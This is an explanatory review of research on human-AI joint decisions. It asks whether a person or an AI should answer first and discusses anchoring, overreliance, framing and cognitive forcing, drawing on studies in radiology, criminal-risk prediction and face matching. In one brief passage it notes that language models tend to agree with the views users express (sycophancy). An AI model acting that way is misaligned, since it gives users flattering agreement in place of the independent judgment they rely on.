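# Order, option sets and framing in human-AI decisions: should the person or the AI decide first?

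## Joint decisions and the terms used to study them

Research on human-AI decision-making covers judgments to which a person and an AI system both contribute. Doctors read medical images with software that marks suspicious areas, moderators rule on posts that a model has flagged, and many people ask a chatbot about money or health before they act. In most of these arrangements, the person gives the final answer and is responsible for it. Researchers in psychology, computer science and medicine compare the joint answer with what the person or the system would have produced alone, and study which features of the arrangement make the joint answer better or worse.

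An emergency department doctor and an AI system might both read a chest X-ray of a man with a cough and a fever. Whoever sets up the software has to choose the order, which means deciding whether the system's reading appears on the doctor's screen before she looks at the film, next to it, or only after she has entered her own reading. Someone also has to choose the option set, the alternatives from which the final choice comes. If the system lists pneumonia, heart failure and "no abnormality" and the doctor picks one, those three are the option set, and it leaves out a small tumor behind the heart. Framing means a change in wording or presentation that leaves the underlying facts unchanged. For example, the same output can be worded as "a 10 percent chance of a tumor" or "a 90 percent chance of no tumor."

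Designers do not always make these choices on purpose. In *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, a column for interface designers, Yocco (2026) says that most AI products show the recommendation first because this is simpler to build and feels helpful. He gives no count to support "most", but the reason is plausible.

### Who answers first

Three arrangements recur in the research. For the doctor and the X-ray they run as follows.

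| Step | AI-first | Human-first | Independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI's reading appears, before the film or with it | The doctor studies the film and records a reading | The doctor and the AI each read the film without seeing the other's answer |
| 2 | The doctor studies the film with that reading in view | The AI's reading appears | A preset rule combines the two readings |
| 3 | The doctor gives the final answer | The doctor keeps her reading or revises it | The result of the rule is the final answer |

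Researchers also call AI-first "concurrent" or "one-step" and human-first "sequential" or "two-step". AI-first includes showing the AI's answer before the film and showing the two together, because in both cases the doctor sees the answer before committing to her own. When the doctor and the AI judge independently, the rule for combining their judgments can be simple, such as averaging their two probabilities or calling in another doctor whenever their readings differ.

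*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides the field a little differently, into assistance, combination and delegation. Assistance includes both AI-first and human-first workflows and is by far the most popular. Combination merges independent judgments and is rarer in the literature. One project used it to find supernovae, merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. Delegation sends each case to either the person or the model, as when a platform's software removes obviously prohibited posts and passes ambiguous ones to a moderator. Only one party answers each case, so the question of who goes first does not come up.

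In a human-first order, the AI may or may not receive the doctor's reading. Software that analyzes only the film doesn't receive it, but a chatbot does if the doctor types that the film looks like pneumonia to her and asks whether it agrees. Language models tend to agree with views their users express, which is called sycophancy. People create the same problem with human advisors. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) point to evidence that advice improves accuracy most when advisors judge independently. They argue that thinking a decision through beforehand makes people more likely to reveal their own conclusion when they ask for advice.

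### Terms for the use of advice

The initial judgment is the answer a person gives, or would give, before seeing the AI's answer, such as the "pneumonia" that the doctor enters on her own. It is recorded under human-first but can't be observed under AI-first, so researchers have to estimate it there, for instance by having the same participants judge the same cases unaided beforehand.

Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong. The system labels a film "no fracture", a rib is cracked, and the doctor signs the report. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right: the system marks the crack and she dismisses the mark as a shadow. These definitions look simple, but Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that they can mislead. They define a person's reliance level as a conditional probability:

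γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ initial judgment)

Guo and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI agree, because nobody can tell whose answer the person followed. They then compare γ with the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose given the same information.

For example, suppose the doctor and the AI disagree about a fracture on 100 films. The AI is right on 70 and the doctor on 30, but nothing in the films helps her tell who is right. She follows the AI on 80 films, where it is right on 56 and wrong on 24. She keeps her own reading on the other 20 and is right on 6, for a total of 62 correct answers. Counted film by film, her main fault is overreliance, which causes 24 errors, against 14 from underreliance. Yet she would have scored 70 by always following the AI. Her γ is 0.8 and the rational level is 1, so by the measure of Guo and colleagues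 she relies on the AI too little. They describe the same contradiction in published experiments. Overreliance is still conventionally counted case by case, but a designer cannot tell from that count whether people should follow the system more or less. The count also does not separate, as Guo and colleagues do, following the AI at the wrong overall rate from following it on the wrong cases.

Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees on the answer they finally give. For example, a doctor who would have measured a spot on the lung at 8 millimeters by herself might write 10 after seeing the AI's measurement of 12. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of searching and judging for oneself, as when a doctor reads the AI's "no fracture" and doesn't check the ribs. An anchored doctor still makes her own assessment, but from a skewed starting point.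 Both biases can lead to identical reports, so it is hard to tell from outcomes alone which one was the cause.

Most of these systems are meant to achieve complementarity, which means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. If the doctor reads 80 of 100 films correctly and the AI reads 85, then 88 together is complementarity and 83 is not, although 83 is still a gain for the doctor. There is good reason to hope for complementarity because, as Nalisnick and colleagues point out, a doctor who has cared for a patient for years knows things that no model can learn from records. But the results have often been disappointing, and Guo and colleagues cite several studies in which the pair did worse than the AI alone.

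### Anchors and frames

Two of these ideas are much older than the AI systems. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated it. The median estimate was 25 in groups that received the number 10 and 45 in groups that received 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

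In another experiment, they gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard, without suggesting a number. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 for those who saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8. The right answer is 40,320. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, the students multiplied the first few figures and adjusted upward too little, so they anchored on their own partial result. A person who answers before the AI likewise has an anchor in their own initial thinking.

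Unlike an AI system's advice, the wheel's number carried no information. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, prefers to treat anchoring as a heuristic that can backfire. Someone bidding on a four-bedroom house does well to start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust. By the same reasoning, a doctor does not make a mistake merely by moving toward an accurate system's reading. Whether she moved too far depends on how good she and the system each are.

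*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the classic demonstration of framing. Respondents read that a disease would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most respondents, 72 percent, chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programs, with the same outcomes and probabilities, but described in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Most of this group chose the gamble.

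### Advice before or after one's own answer

Neither line of work involved an advisor. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, studied the arrangement that now looks closest to a person using an AI system. In a judge-advisor system one person, the judge, makes the decision, and one or more advisors only supply opinions. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains why psychologists needed it: research on groups dealt mostly with equal partners, and research on individuals left other people out. In the usual procedure the judge forms an opinion, receives advice, and then gives a final answer, which is human-first under another name. For numerical questions researchers measure how far the judge moved:

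advice taking = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A doctor who goes from 8 millimeters to 9 after seeing the AI's 12 scores 0.25. A score of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. In these experiments judges generally give their own opinion too much weight, which is called egocentric discounting. Treffenstädt reports that studies able to compare explanations for this lend more support to two of them than to anchoring on the first estimate: people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the advice, and they overrate their own judgment.

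The formula needs an initial estimate, so it does not work when the advice comes first. Comparing the two orders takes separate groups. In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) asked students to estimate the years of 100 historical events. In their first experiment, with 120 students, 40 served as advisors, 40 made their own estimate before seeing an advisor's, and 40 saw the advisor's estimate before making their own. Both groups of advisees then judged how likely the advisor was to be close to the truth. They had the same information by then, so their confidence should have matched, but those who had seen the advice first were more confident in it. Koehler and Beauregard argue that the advisor's number had shifted what these students took to be their own independent estimate, and that the students then read the closeness of the two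 estimates as confirmation.

The results in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) do not fit this neatly. Participants guessed the ages of people in photographs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, one survey of 605 people used the median guess of an earlier group as the advice. People who saw the advice first had less confidence in it than people who guessed first, and they tended to give final answers a little above or below it, which Rader and colleagues call pushing away. In a further experiment with 1,232 people, some of the advice was absurdly high or low, and the advice-first group stayed too close to that advice. Overall, people were more accurate when they guessed first, and with either order they were more accurate than with no advice.

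The two teams disagree about how early advice affects confidence, perhaps because their tasks differed. Anyone looking at a face has some evidence to weigh against a suggested number, but a question about the founding year of the Ming dynasty usually provides none. These experiments give no reason to expect the effect to always go in one direction. The later experiments with AI systems, in which order also changes how often people agree with the AI, need to be interpreted case by case.

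Having an initial judgment can also make people less accurate. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012), 67 students estimated the calories in various foods. One group wrote down an estimate and then saw five other people's. The other group saw six estimates without learning what the food was. The second group was more accurate, with an average error of 66.0 calories against 76.2, but felt less sure of its answers. The group that knew the food kept its first estimate unchanged on 52.5 percent of the questions. The gap was nearly the same (66.1 against 76.0) in a follow-up study that did not ask for a first estimate, so knowing the name of the food was apparently enough for people to form a view and favor it.

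That follow-up is why the definition of an initial judgment includes the answer a person "would give". A doctor who sees the film and the AI's reading together may well form a view that no one records. But the study only weakly supports showing the AI's answer first, because its more accurate group never saw the case and had six opinions to weigh, while the doctor has one.

### The final say

Guo and colleagues note that people often prefer AI-advised decisions to full automation because a human keeps control. This control is useful because the doctor can overrule the system, and she may know about an old injury that explains the shadow. But the three design choices still have to be made, because the system may have supplied what she bases her final decision on.

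The system may have already supplied an answer. Yocco describes how filling in a field in advance changes the user's task from working out a value to deciding whether the displayed value is close enough. A doctor who finds "12 mm" already in the report can delete it, but she has no measurement of her own to compare it with. If Koehler and Beauregard are right, any reading she then makes may already have shifted toward 12, even if it feels like her own. This improves the report if the system measures better than she does, but if her job is to catch its errors, it removes part of the reason for asking her.

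The AI may instead have supplied the list of options. A doctor who chooses freely among pneumonia, heart failure and "no abnormality" still hasn't decided whether those are the right three to consider. If the patient has a tumor, most software would let her type it in as a fourth diagnosis, but she would have to think of it without a prompt on the screen.

Wording can influence a choice even when no one has recommended an answer. Respondents in the disease problem had complete control over their choice and no advisor to defer to, yet the majority preference reversed when the programs were described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved.

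## How people move toward the AI's answer when it comes first

A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may shift her measurement toward it for several reasons, which call for different remedies. More time might help if she stopped thinking too soon, but if she trusts the system more than its accuracy warrants, she needs to know its error rate.

### Adjustment, search and deference

Tversky and Kahneman explain anchoring as insufficient adjustment. On this account, a doctor who sees the AI's number first adjusts from it and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so a hurried doctor stops sooner. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on a version of this idea in which it is reasonable to stop early, giving up some accuracy to save time.

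Confirmatory search changes which parts of an X-ray a radiologist examines. If the AI's label is "pneumonia", she looks for cloudy patches in the lungs, finds one, and never checks the area behind the heart. Her judgment then rests on only part of the X-ray, even if she weighs what she sees perfectly well.

Deference requires neither of these. She thinks the system is usually right, so she takes its answer unless something on the film clearly contradicts it.

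All three raise the rate of agreement with the AI, so that rate cannot show which one is at work. Other data could.

| Route | What should weaken the effect | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | More time, or a reason to make more effort | Answers partway between the AI's and the person's own |
| Confirmatory search | A prompt to check the rest of the film | Eye movements or notes that cluster on features fitting the AI's answer |
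| Deference | Learning that the AI is less accurate than it seemed | Quick, exact copies of the AI's answer, and the same final answers in either order |

None of these signs is conclusive. A doctor who sensibly averages two equally good readings also ends up with an answer between them. Comparing the two orders is more useful, because someone who only weighs information should reach the same conclusion whichever piece came first. But if people agree with the AI more when its answer comes first, the reason may be that those who answered before seeing it were reluctant to change their answers.

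Rastogi and colleagues put the routes into one formula. For a yes-or-no question, a person's final odds of "yes" are

odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ

The evidence ratio is how much more likely the features of the case are if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". The AI ratio is the same comparison for the AI's output, and the prior ratio is how much more likely the person thought "yes" was than "no" beforehand. With all three exponents at 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief. Anchoring means that β is above 1, so the AI's output counts for more than it should. Selective use of evidence distorts α. A person who defers to the AI can have every exponent at 1 and still follow it, because she believes it is accurate, which makes her AI ratio large.

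### Radiologists and the red triangle

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven worked AI-first and eight human-first. The AI, a set of eight neural networks, gave a confidence level for every finding, and a red triangle flagged those at 0.6 or higher. A finding counted as truly present if at least half of an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it.

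Only 7 percent of the findings were present, so the radiologists and the AI mostly agreed that there was nothing to report. The AI-first group agreed with the AI on 91 percent of findings overall, and the human-first group on 89 percent. The difference was larger for findings the AI flagged. The AI-first group marked 71 percent of these as present, compared with 65 percent in the human-first group. For findings the AI did not flag, the figures were 7 percent in the AI-first group and 8 percent in the human-first group.

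Comparing findings just above and just below the 0.6 threshold gives a sharper test. A confidence of 0.59 is almost the same evidence as 0.61, and the radiologists could see both numbers, but only the higher one came with a triangle. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the probability of marking a finding jumped at the threshold by 0.24 in the AI-first group and by 0.11 in the human-first group. The AI-first radiologists marked more findings than the human-first radiologists just above the threshold (48 against 40 percent) and fewer just below it (20 against 25 percent).

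Radiologists who used the AI's confidence as evidence would have treated cases just above and just below the threshold nearly alike, so weighing the AI's output carefully does not explain the jump. Anchoring on the flag would explain it, and so would cruder deference, in which radiologists glanced at the triangles and ignored the numbers.

The effect almost disappeared for critical findings, those that need immediate care. When the AI flagged one, the AI-first group marked it 67 percent of the time and the human-first group 65 percent. For flagged findings that were not critical, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical ones. But they chose this breakdown after seeing the main results, so it still needs a separate test.

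Accuracy was nearly equal, at 91 percent for the AI-first group and 90 percent for the human-first group, while the AI alone reached 94 percent. The difference between the groups was small partly because the AI-first radiologists followed the AI's flags whether the flags were right or wrong. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the AI-first group scored 96 percent when the AI was correct, compared with 94 percent for the human-first group. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group scored 62 percent and the human-first group 66 percent. The AI-first radiologists also rated the AI as more useful, although it had barely improved their results.

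The sample was small. Before analyzing the data, Fogliato and colleagues estimated the study's statistical power at about 60 percent, so it had about a 40 percent chance of missing a real one-point difference in overall agreement. They also set the significance threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05, and the difference between 71 and 65 percent is significant only at that more lenient threshold (p = 0.07). The evidence for the jump at the flag is much stronger (p < 0.01).

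It is also unclear which group produced the gap. The AI-first radiologists may have moved toward the AI's answers, or the human-first radiologists may have stuck with their own. The human-first group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. There is some sign that the AI-first radiologists were not copying blindly. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent in the human-first group, although these estimates are imprecise.

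### Judging guilt with a planted error

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested how a wrong AI answer affects people's judgments. In the experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements, all pointing to guilt or all pointing to innocence. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. The setup imitated RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending.

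Participants judged every case twice, once with the AI's rating on the screen, which they could confirm or modify, and once with it off the screen. The AI's rating came first for 76 people, and 74 gave their own judgment first.

On the case with the error, 66.2 percent of those who had not yet seen the AI's rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had. The second group could no longer see the rating, and many had just declined to confirm it, but it still affected what they gave as their own opinion. Koehler and Beauregard inferred a similar shift from their students' confidence in advice about historical dates.

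Yet only 25 of the 150 people confirmed the wrong rating, 15 in the AI-first group and 10 in the human-first group. Another 58 corrected it, and the largest share, 67, chose "medium". If people had mainly been deferring to the AI, many more should have confirmed its rating. Those who chose "medium" may have started to adjust but stopped too soon, or they may no longer have known whether to believe the witnesses or the AI.

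The drop from 66.2 to 36.8 percent makes the result look clearer for designers than it is, because it compares judgments made after seeing the AI's rating with judgments made without any AI. Once both groups had seen the rating, 34.2 percent of the AI-first group and 43.2 percent of the human-first group were right about the third case, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agudo and colleagues had hoped that answering first would work as cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept advice, but many who had judged correctly changed their answer when they saw the wrong rating.

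Agudo and colleagues' second experiment, which was preregistered, had 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries. The AI got three of the nine cases wrong, and the researchers left out ambiguous testimony so that the right verdict was obvious. Participants rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 28.2 among people who had seen the AI's rating and 18.1 among those who had not. In the opposite situation, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8. The AI's errors therefore moved people's average judgments by 9 or 10 points but left them on the correct side of the scale.

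When people could see the AI's rating, order again made no detectable difference. In the AI-first group, 24.2 percent went along with at least one of the three errors, compared with 21.1 percent in the human-first group. All three of those cases were judged correctly by 29.5 percent of the AI-first group and 31.3 percent of the human-first group.

Early advice can help when it is correct. In the first experiment, 63.2 percent of people who had seen the AI's rating judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1 percent of those who had not. This benefit did not reappear in the second experiment, perhaps because the cases were easier and the AI's rating could add little.

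### Does more time weaken the pull?

If people stop adjusting too soon, giving them more time should help. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants predicted whether students would pass a class. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 students with the AI's prediction in view from the start, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, making it wrong. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. The researchers concluded that more time reduces anchoring.

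Collins objects that the experiment measured only disagreement with the AI. One participant might start from the AI's answer and adjust, while another accepts it unless she sees a clear reason not to. Both will find more reasons to disagree if they have more time, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. The researchers had also told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate, and chose practice cases on which it was, although its real accuracy on the test data was 66.5 percent. Participants who believed the higher figure had good reason to follow the AI.

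The formula of Rastogi and colleagues shows how serious this objection is. Suppose one participant knows the AI's real accuracy, so her AI ratio is 0.665/0.335, or about 2. If she is anchored, with β at 2.5, the AI's prediction multiplies her odds by 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Another participant is not anchored (β = 1) but believes the figure of 85 percent, so her AI ratio is 0.85/0.15, which is also about 5.7. Given the same evidence and prior beliefs, the two will make the same choice on every case, so counting how often they disagree with the AI cannot show which of them is anchored. An experiment would have to vary what people believe about the AI's accuracy, or vary the order.

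The effect of time was also fragile. Collins points out that it barely reached statistical significance and that the study was not preregistered. The second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people, gives it little support. One group had 25 seconds for cases on which the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for the rest, while another had about 18 seconds for every case. When the AI was wrong and its confidence low, the first group was right 37.5 percent of the time and the second 36.4 percent. The rate rose to 43.8 percent only in a group that had the extra time and also saw that the AI's confidence was low. People who worked without the AI were right on 61.8 percent of the same cases.

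A reason to trust the AI less may therefore be what helped, as deference would predict. The experiment cannot settle this, because every group that saw the confidence level also got the extra time. Overall accuracy was between 61.0 and 61.9 percent in all five groups, including the one without AI. Collins explains that whatever made people follow wrong predictions less often also made them follow right ones less often. He suspects that if the AI really had been 85 percent accurate, people would have moved toward it too little.

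A more recent study of experts does find an effect of time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, the experts had a time limit for half the images. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's number carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier one, and its weight was greater under time pressure.

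Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but it could equally be good judgment. They cite the view that it is generally rational to give independent, well-intentioned advice about half the weight, and the experts' estimates did improve with the AI. In about 7 percent of the AI-assisted estimates, though, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of these reversals may have occurred because people's judgments ordinarily vary when they see the same image twice. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which time pressure made people rely on automation less, so whether time pressure raises or lowers reliance probably depends on the task.

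### Money and trust in the source

Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, but it seems to make people rely less on AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), payment made participants more likely to override the advice, and their accuracy improved. This suggests that some people follow an AI to save effort, and stop when they are paid to be accurate. However, payment did little to restore participants' willingness to say "I don't know". In one of the studies, unpaid participants chose that answer 35 percent of the time without advice and 1 percent with it. Paid participants with advice chose it 7 percent of the time.

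Advice may influence people just as much when they think less of its source. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis visible from the start. Human experts wrote all eight, six right and two wrong, but half the physicians were told that the suggestions came from an AI system. The radiologists in the group rated the "AI" advice as worse, yet the label made no detectable difference to their accuracy, and wrong advice lowered it as much under either label. If people defer because they think well of the source, the "AI" advice should have had less influence. Gaube and colleagues allow that the difference in ratings may have been too small to change what the radiologists did.

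Their results also give weak evidence of confirmatory search. Doctors were much more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice on two X-rays where the abnormality was in a place that doctors often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A wrong suggestion gives a doctor no reason to look there. But a right suggestion would also help most with such X-rays, and without a group that worked unaided, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from wrong advice hurting and how much from right advice helping. Recording the doctors' eye movements would be a more direct test.

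Individual physicians differed a great deal. About 28 percent of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and about as many gave a wrong diagnosis both times. An average effect may therefore hide large differences in how people rely on the AI.

### Experiments in which order had no effect, or the opposite one

A year before the X-ray study, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested for anchoring in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* and did not find it. They asked 531 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate how likely offenders were to be rearrested within three years. For 25 offenders, participants saw a statistical tool's estimate, either alongside the offender's description or after making their own estimate.

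The human-first group ended closer to the tool's estimate than the AI-first group did, at an average distance of 13.3 percentage points compared with 16.1. Before seeing the estimate, the human-first group had been 18.8 points away. In yes-or-no predictions, each group disagreed with the tool in 34.6 percent of cases. The AI-first group was right 57.4 percent of the time and the human-first group 57.6 percent, while the tool alone was right about 66 percent of the time.

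Perhaps a new number and a second chance to answer encourage people to move, whatever they think of the number. The human-first participants also reported revising their estimates in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent in the AI-first group. The radiologists had the same second chance but rarely revised their answers. They were experts with a reading of their own, and revising meant returning to a list of 33 findings. The Mechanical Turk workers had only a short paragraph about a stranger and typically spent about 10 seconds on it. Either difference could explain the contrast, but neither experiment tested them.

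A newer experiment, using a task with no correct answer, found an order effect for text written by a language model. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people in the United States four Amazon products. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then after seeing either Amazon's AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews, and again after seeing the other. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their tone. The AI summary shifted opinions more when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position.

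The AI's summary gained from coming first but the reviews did not, which simple anchoring on whatever people saw first would not explain. A likelier reason is that a summary is a substitute for reading the reviews, and someone who has just read some has less use for it. Everyone in this experiment had already rated the product from its description, so the order that mattered was whether they saw the summary before or after the reviews. For the doctor, the nearest equivalent is whether she reads the AI's report before or after she looks at the film, even if nobody asks her to record a reading in between.

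## What changes when the person answers first

A doctor who records her reading before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. If she has noted a crack in the sixth rib and the AI then reports "no fracture", she will notice the conflict and can look at the rib again. But she has also committed herself to an answer. If she wrote "no fracture" and the AI marks a crack, accepting the mark means admitting that she missed it.

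A doctor who answers first may compare her answer with the AI's, or she may simply stay committed to her own. Either can protect her from wrong advice. A doctor who compares should give up her answer more readily when the AI is right than when it is wrong, while one who is merely committed keeps it either way. A fall in overreliance could come from either, so a study also needs results for correct advice to show that answering first made people think better.

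### Why people keep a first answer

One reason people stick to their first answer is egocentric discounting, the tendency to give one's own opinion too much weight. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018) attributes it to confidence in the first decision combined with little trust in the advice. If so, a doctor who is unsure of her reading may still revise it substantially towards the AI's, even after writing it down.

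A first choice also affects where people look next. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022), participants made a perceptual choice and could then gather more evidence before deciding again. They gathered more from the option they had already chosen, especially if they were confident, and tended to stay with their choice even when it was wrong. The bias disappeared when the experimenters controlled what participants saw. The experiment didn't involve advice, but it suggests that a disagreement with the AI may not help much if the doctor only rechecks the part of the film that convinced her. Software that took her to the spot the AI had marked might help more.

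In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that when correct AI advice contradicted people, they adopted it in only 34 percent of cases.

### Predicting risk with a statistical tool

Early evidence in favor of human-first came from Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. On Mechanical Turk, 1,156 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to be arrested again before trial or to miss their court date, and 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant read 40 short profiles. Some worked alone, some saw a statistical tool's estimate with the profile, and some answered before seeing it. Green and Chen scored every estimate as

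score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave a 30 percent risk to a defendant who then missed court would score 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

| Average score | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| AI-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Human-first, initial judgment | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Human-first, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
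| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who answered before seeing the tool's estimate did better than those who saw it first in both the pretrial and loan settings, by small but statistically significant margins. Even their initial judgments, made without the tool's estimate for that case, scored far better than those of people who worked without the tool throughout. These initial judgments already showed about 70 percent of the improvement over working alone in the pretrial setting and 75 percent in the loan setting. Green and Chen infer that seeing the tool's estimates for earlier cases had trained people. The group that saw the estimate first may have learned just as much, but they never answered unaided, so the study can't show whether they did.

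The results also do not show that answering first made people better at catching the tool's errors. Across the study's conditions, people scored higher the more often they matched the tool. They did not rely on it more when its predictions were better, whether they or the tool answered first.

Order had a clearer effect on racial bias. The AI-first group deviated from the tool's estimates toward higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants, a gap of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points in the human-first group. Green and Chen also report that the racial difference in how strongly the tool pulled estimates upward was 82 percent smaller under human-first. That figure is less secure because they measured the pull from each participant's own initial judgment under human-first, but from other people's average judgment under AI-first. The human-first measure would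 therefore miss any bias already present in the initial judgment.

### Cognitive forcing

Doctors use cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, to interrupt quick judgment when making decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it misidentified the ingredient to remove.

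Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs with two AI-first designs and with no AI. One forcing design required an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared, another showed the suggestion only to people who clicked a button, and the third made people wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient to remove 8 percent of the time in the AI-first designs and 27 percent of the time in the forcing designs. Overreliance fell from 64 to 48 percent. But people without AI were right on 49 percent of the same questions, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm.

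People answered 56 percent of all questions correctly with the AI-first designs and 57 percent with the forcing designs. Forcing must therefore have made people less accurate when the AI was right, which nearly cancelled their gain when it was wrong. From these averages, accuracy when the AI was right was roughly 72 percent with AI-first and 67 percent with forcing. Commitment would produce such a loss, but people who never clicked the button would add to it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the result came from answering first.

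Users were somewhat less satisfied with the forcing designs, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the AI-first ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also reported slightly less trust (3.72 against 3.91) and less wish to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues put more weight on the finding that people who liked and trusted the system less did better when it was wrong. This correlation could mean effective designs annoy people, or just that people who notice an AI's mistakes stop trusting it.

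Both the benefit and the annoyance were greatest among people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Their overreliance fell from 77 to 57 percent with the forcing designs, which they trusted and liked significantly less. Among the other participants, overreliance fell from 50 to 37 percent, a drop that was not significant, and ratings hardly changed.

Asking people to answer first is often impractical with generative AI, because few will draft a report before asking a chatbot to draft it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, instead applied the forcing step to the AI's plan for a writing task. Before reviewing the draft, some of the 214 participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both.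 Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental effort. Doing both had no further benefit. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so the forcing step that users prefer may not be the one that most reduces overreliance.

### Face matching with an accurate AI

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison. In three preregistered experiments, people in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs, but participants did not know this figure. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between AI-first and the alternative in any of the experiments.

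One experiment tested advice on request. Eighty people judged 160 pairs each, half of them with the AI's answer shown from the start and half with the option to press a key to see it. They pressed the key for 26.5 percent of the pairs. When the AI was right, people did slightly better if they saw its answer from the start (p = 0.049). When it was wrong, they did somewhat better with advice on request, but the difference was not significant.

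These averages combine pairs where people asked for the AI's answer with pairs where they did not. People who asked for the answer followed it more than people who saw it automatically. On pairs where people did not ask and the AI was wrong, their odds of being right were about twice as high as when the AI answered first. Asking did not necessarily cause these differences, because people probably asked when they were unsure.

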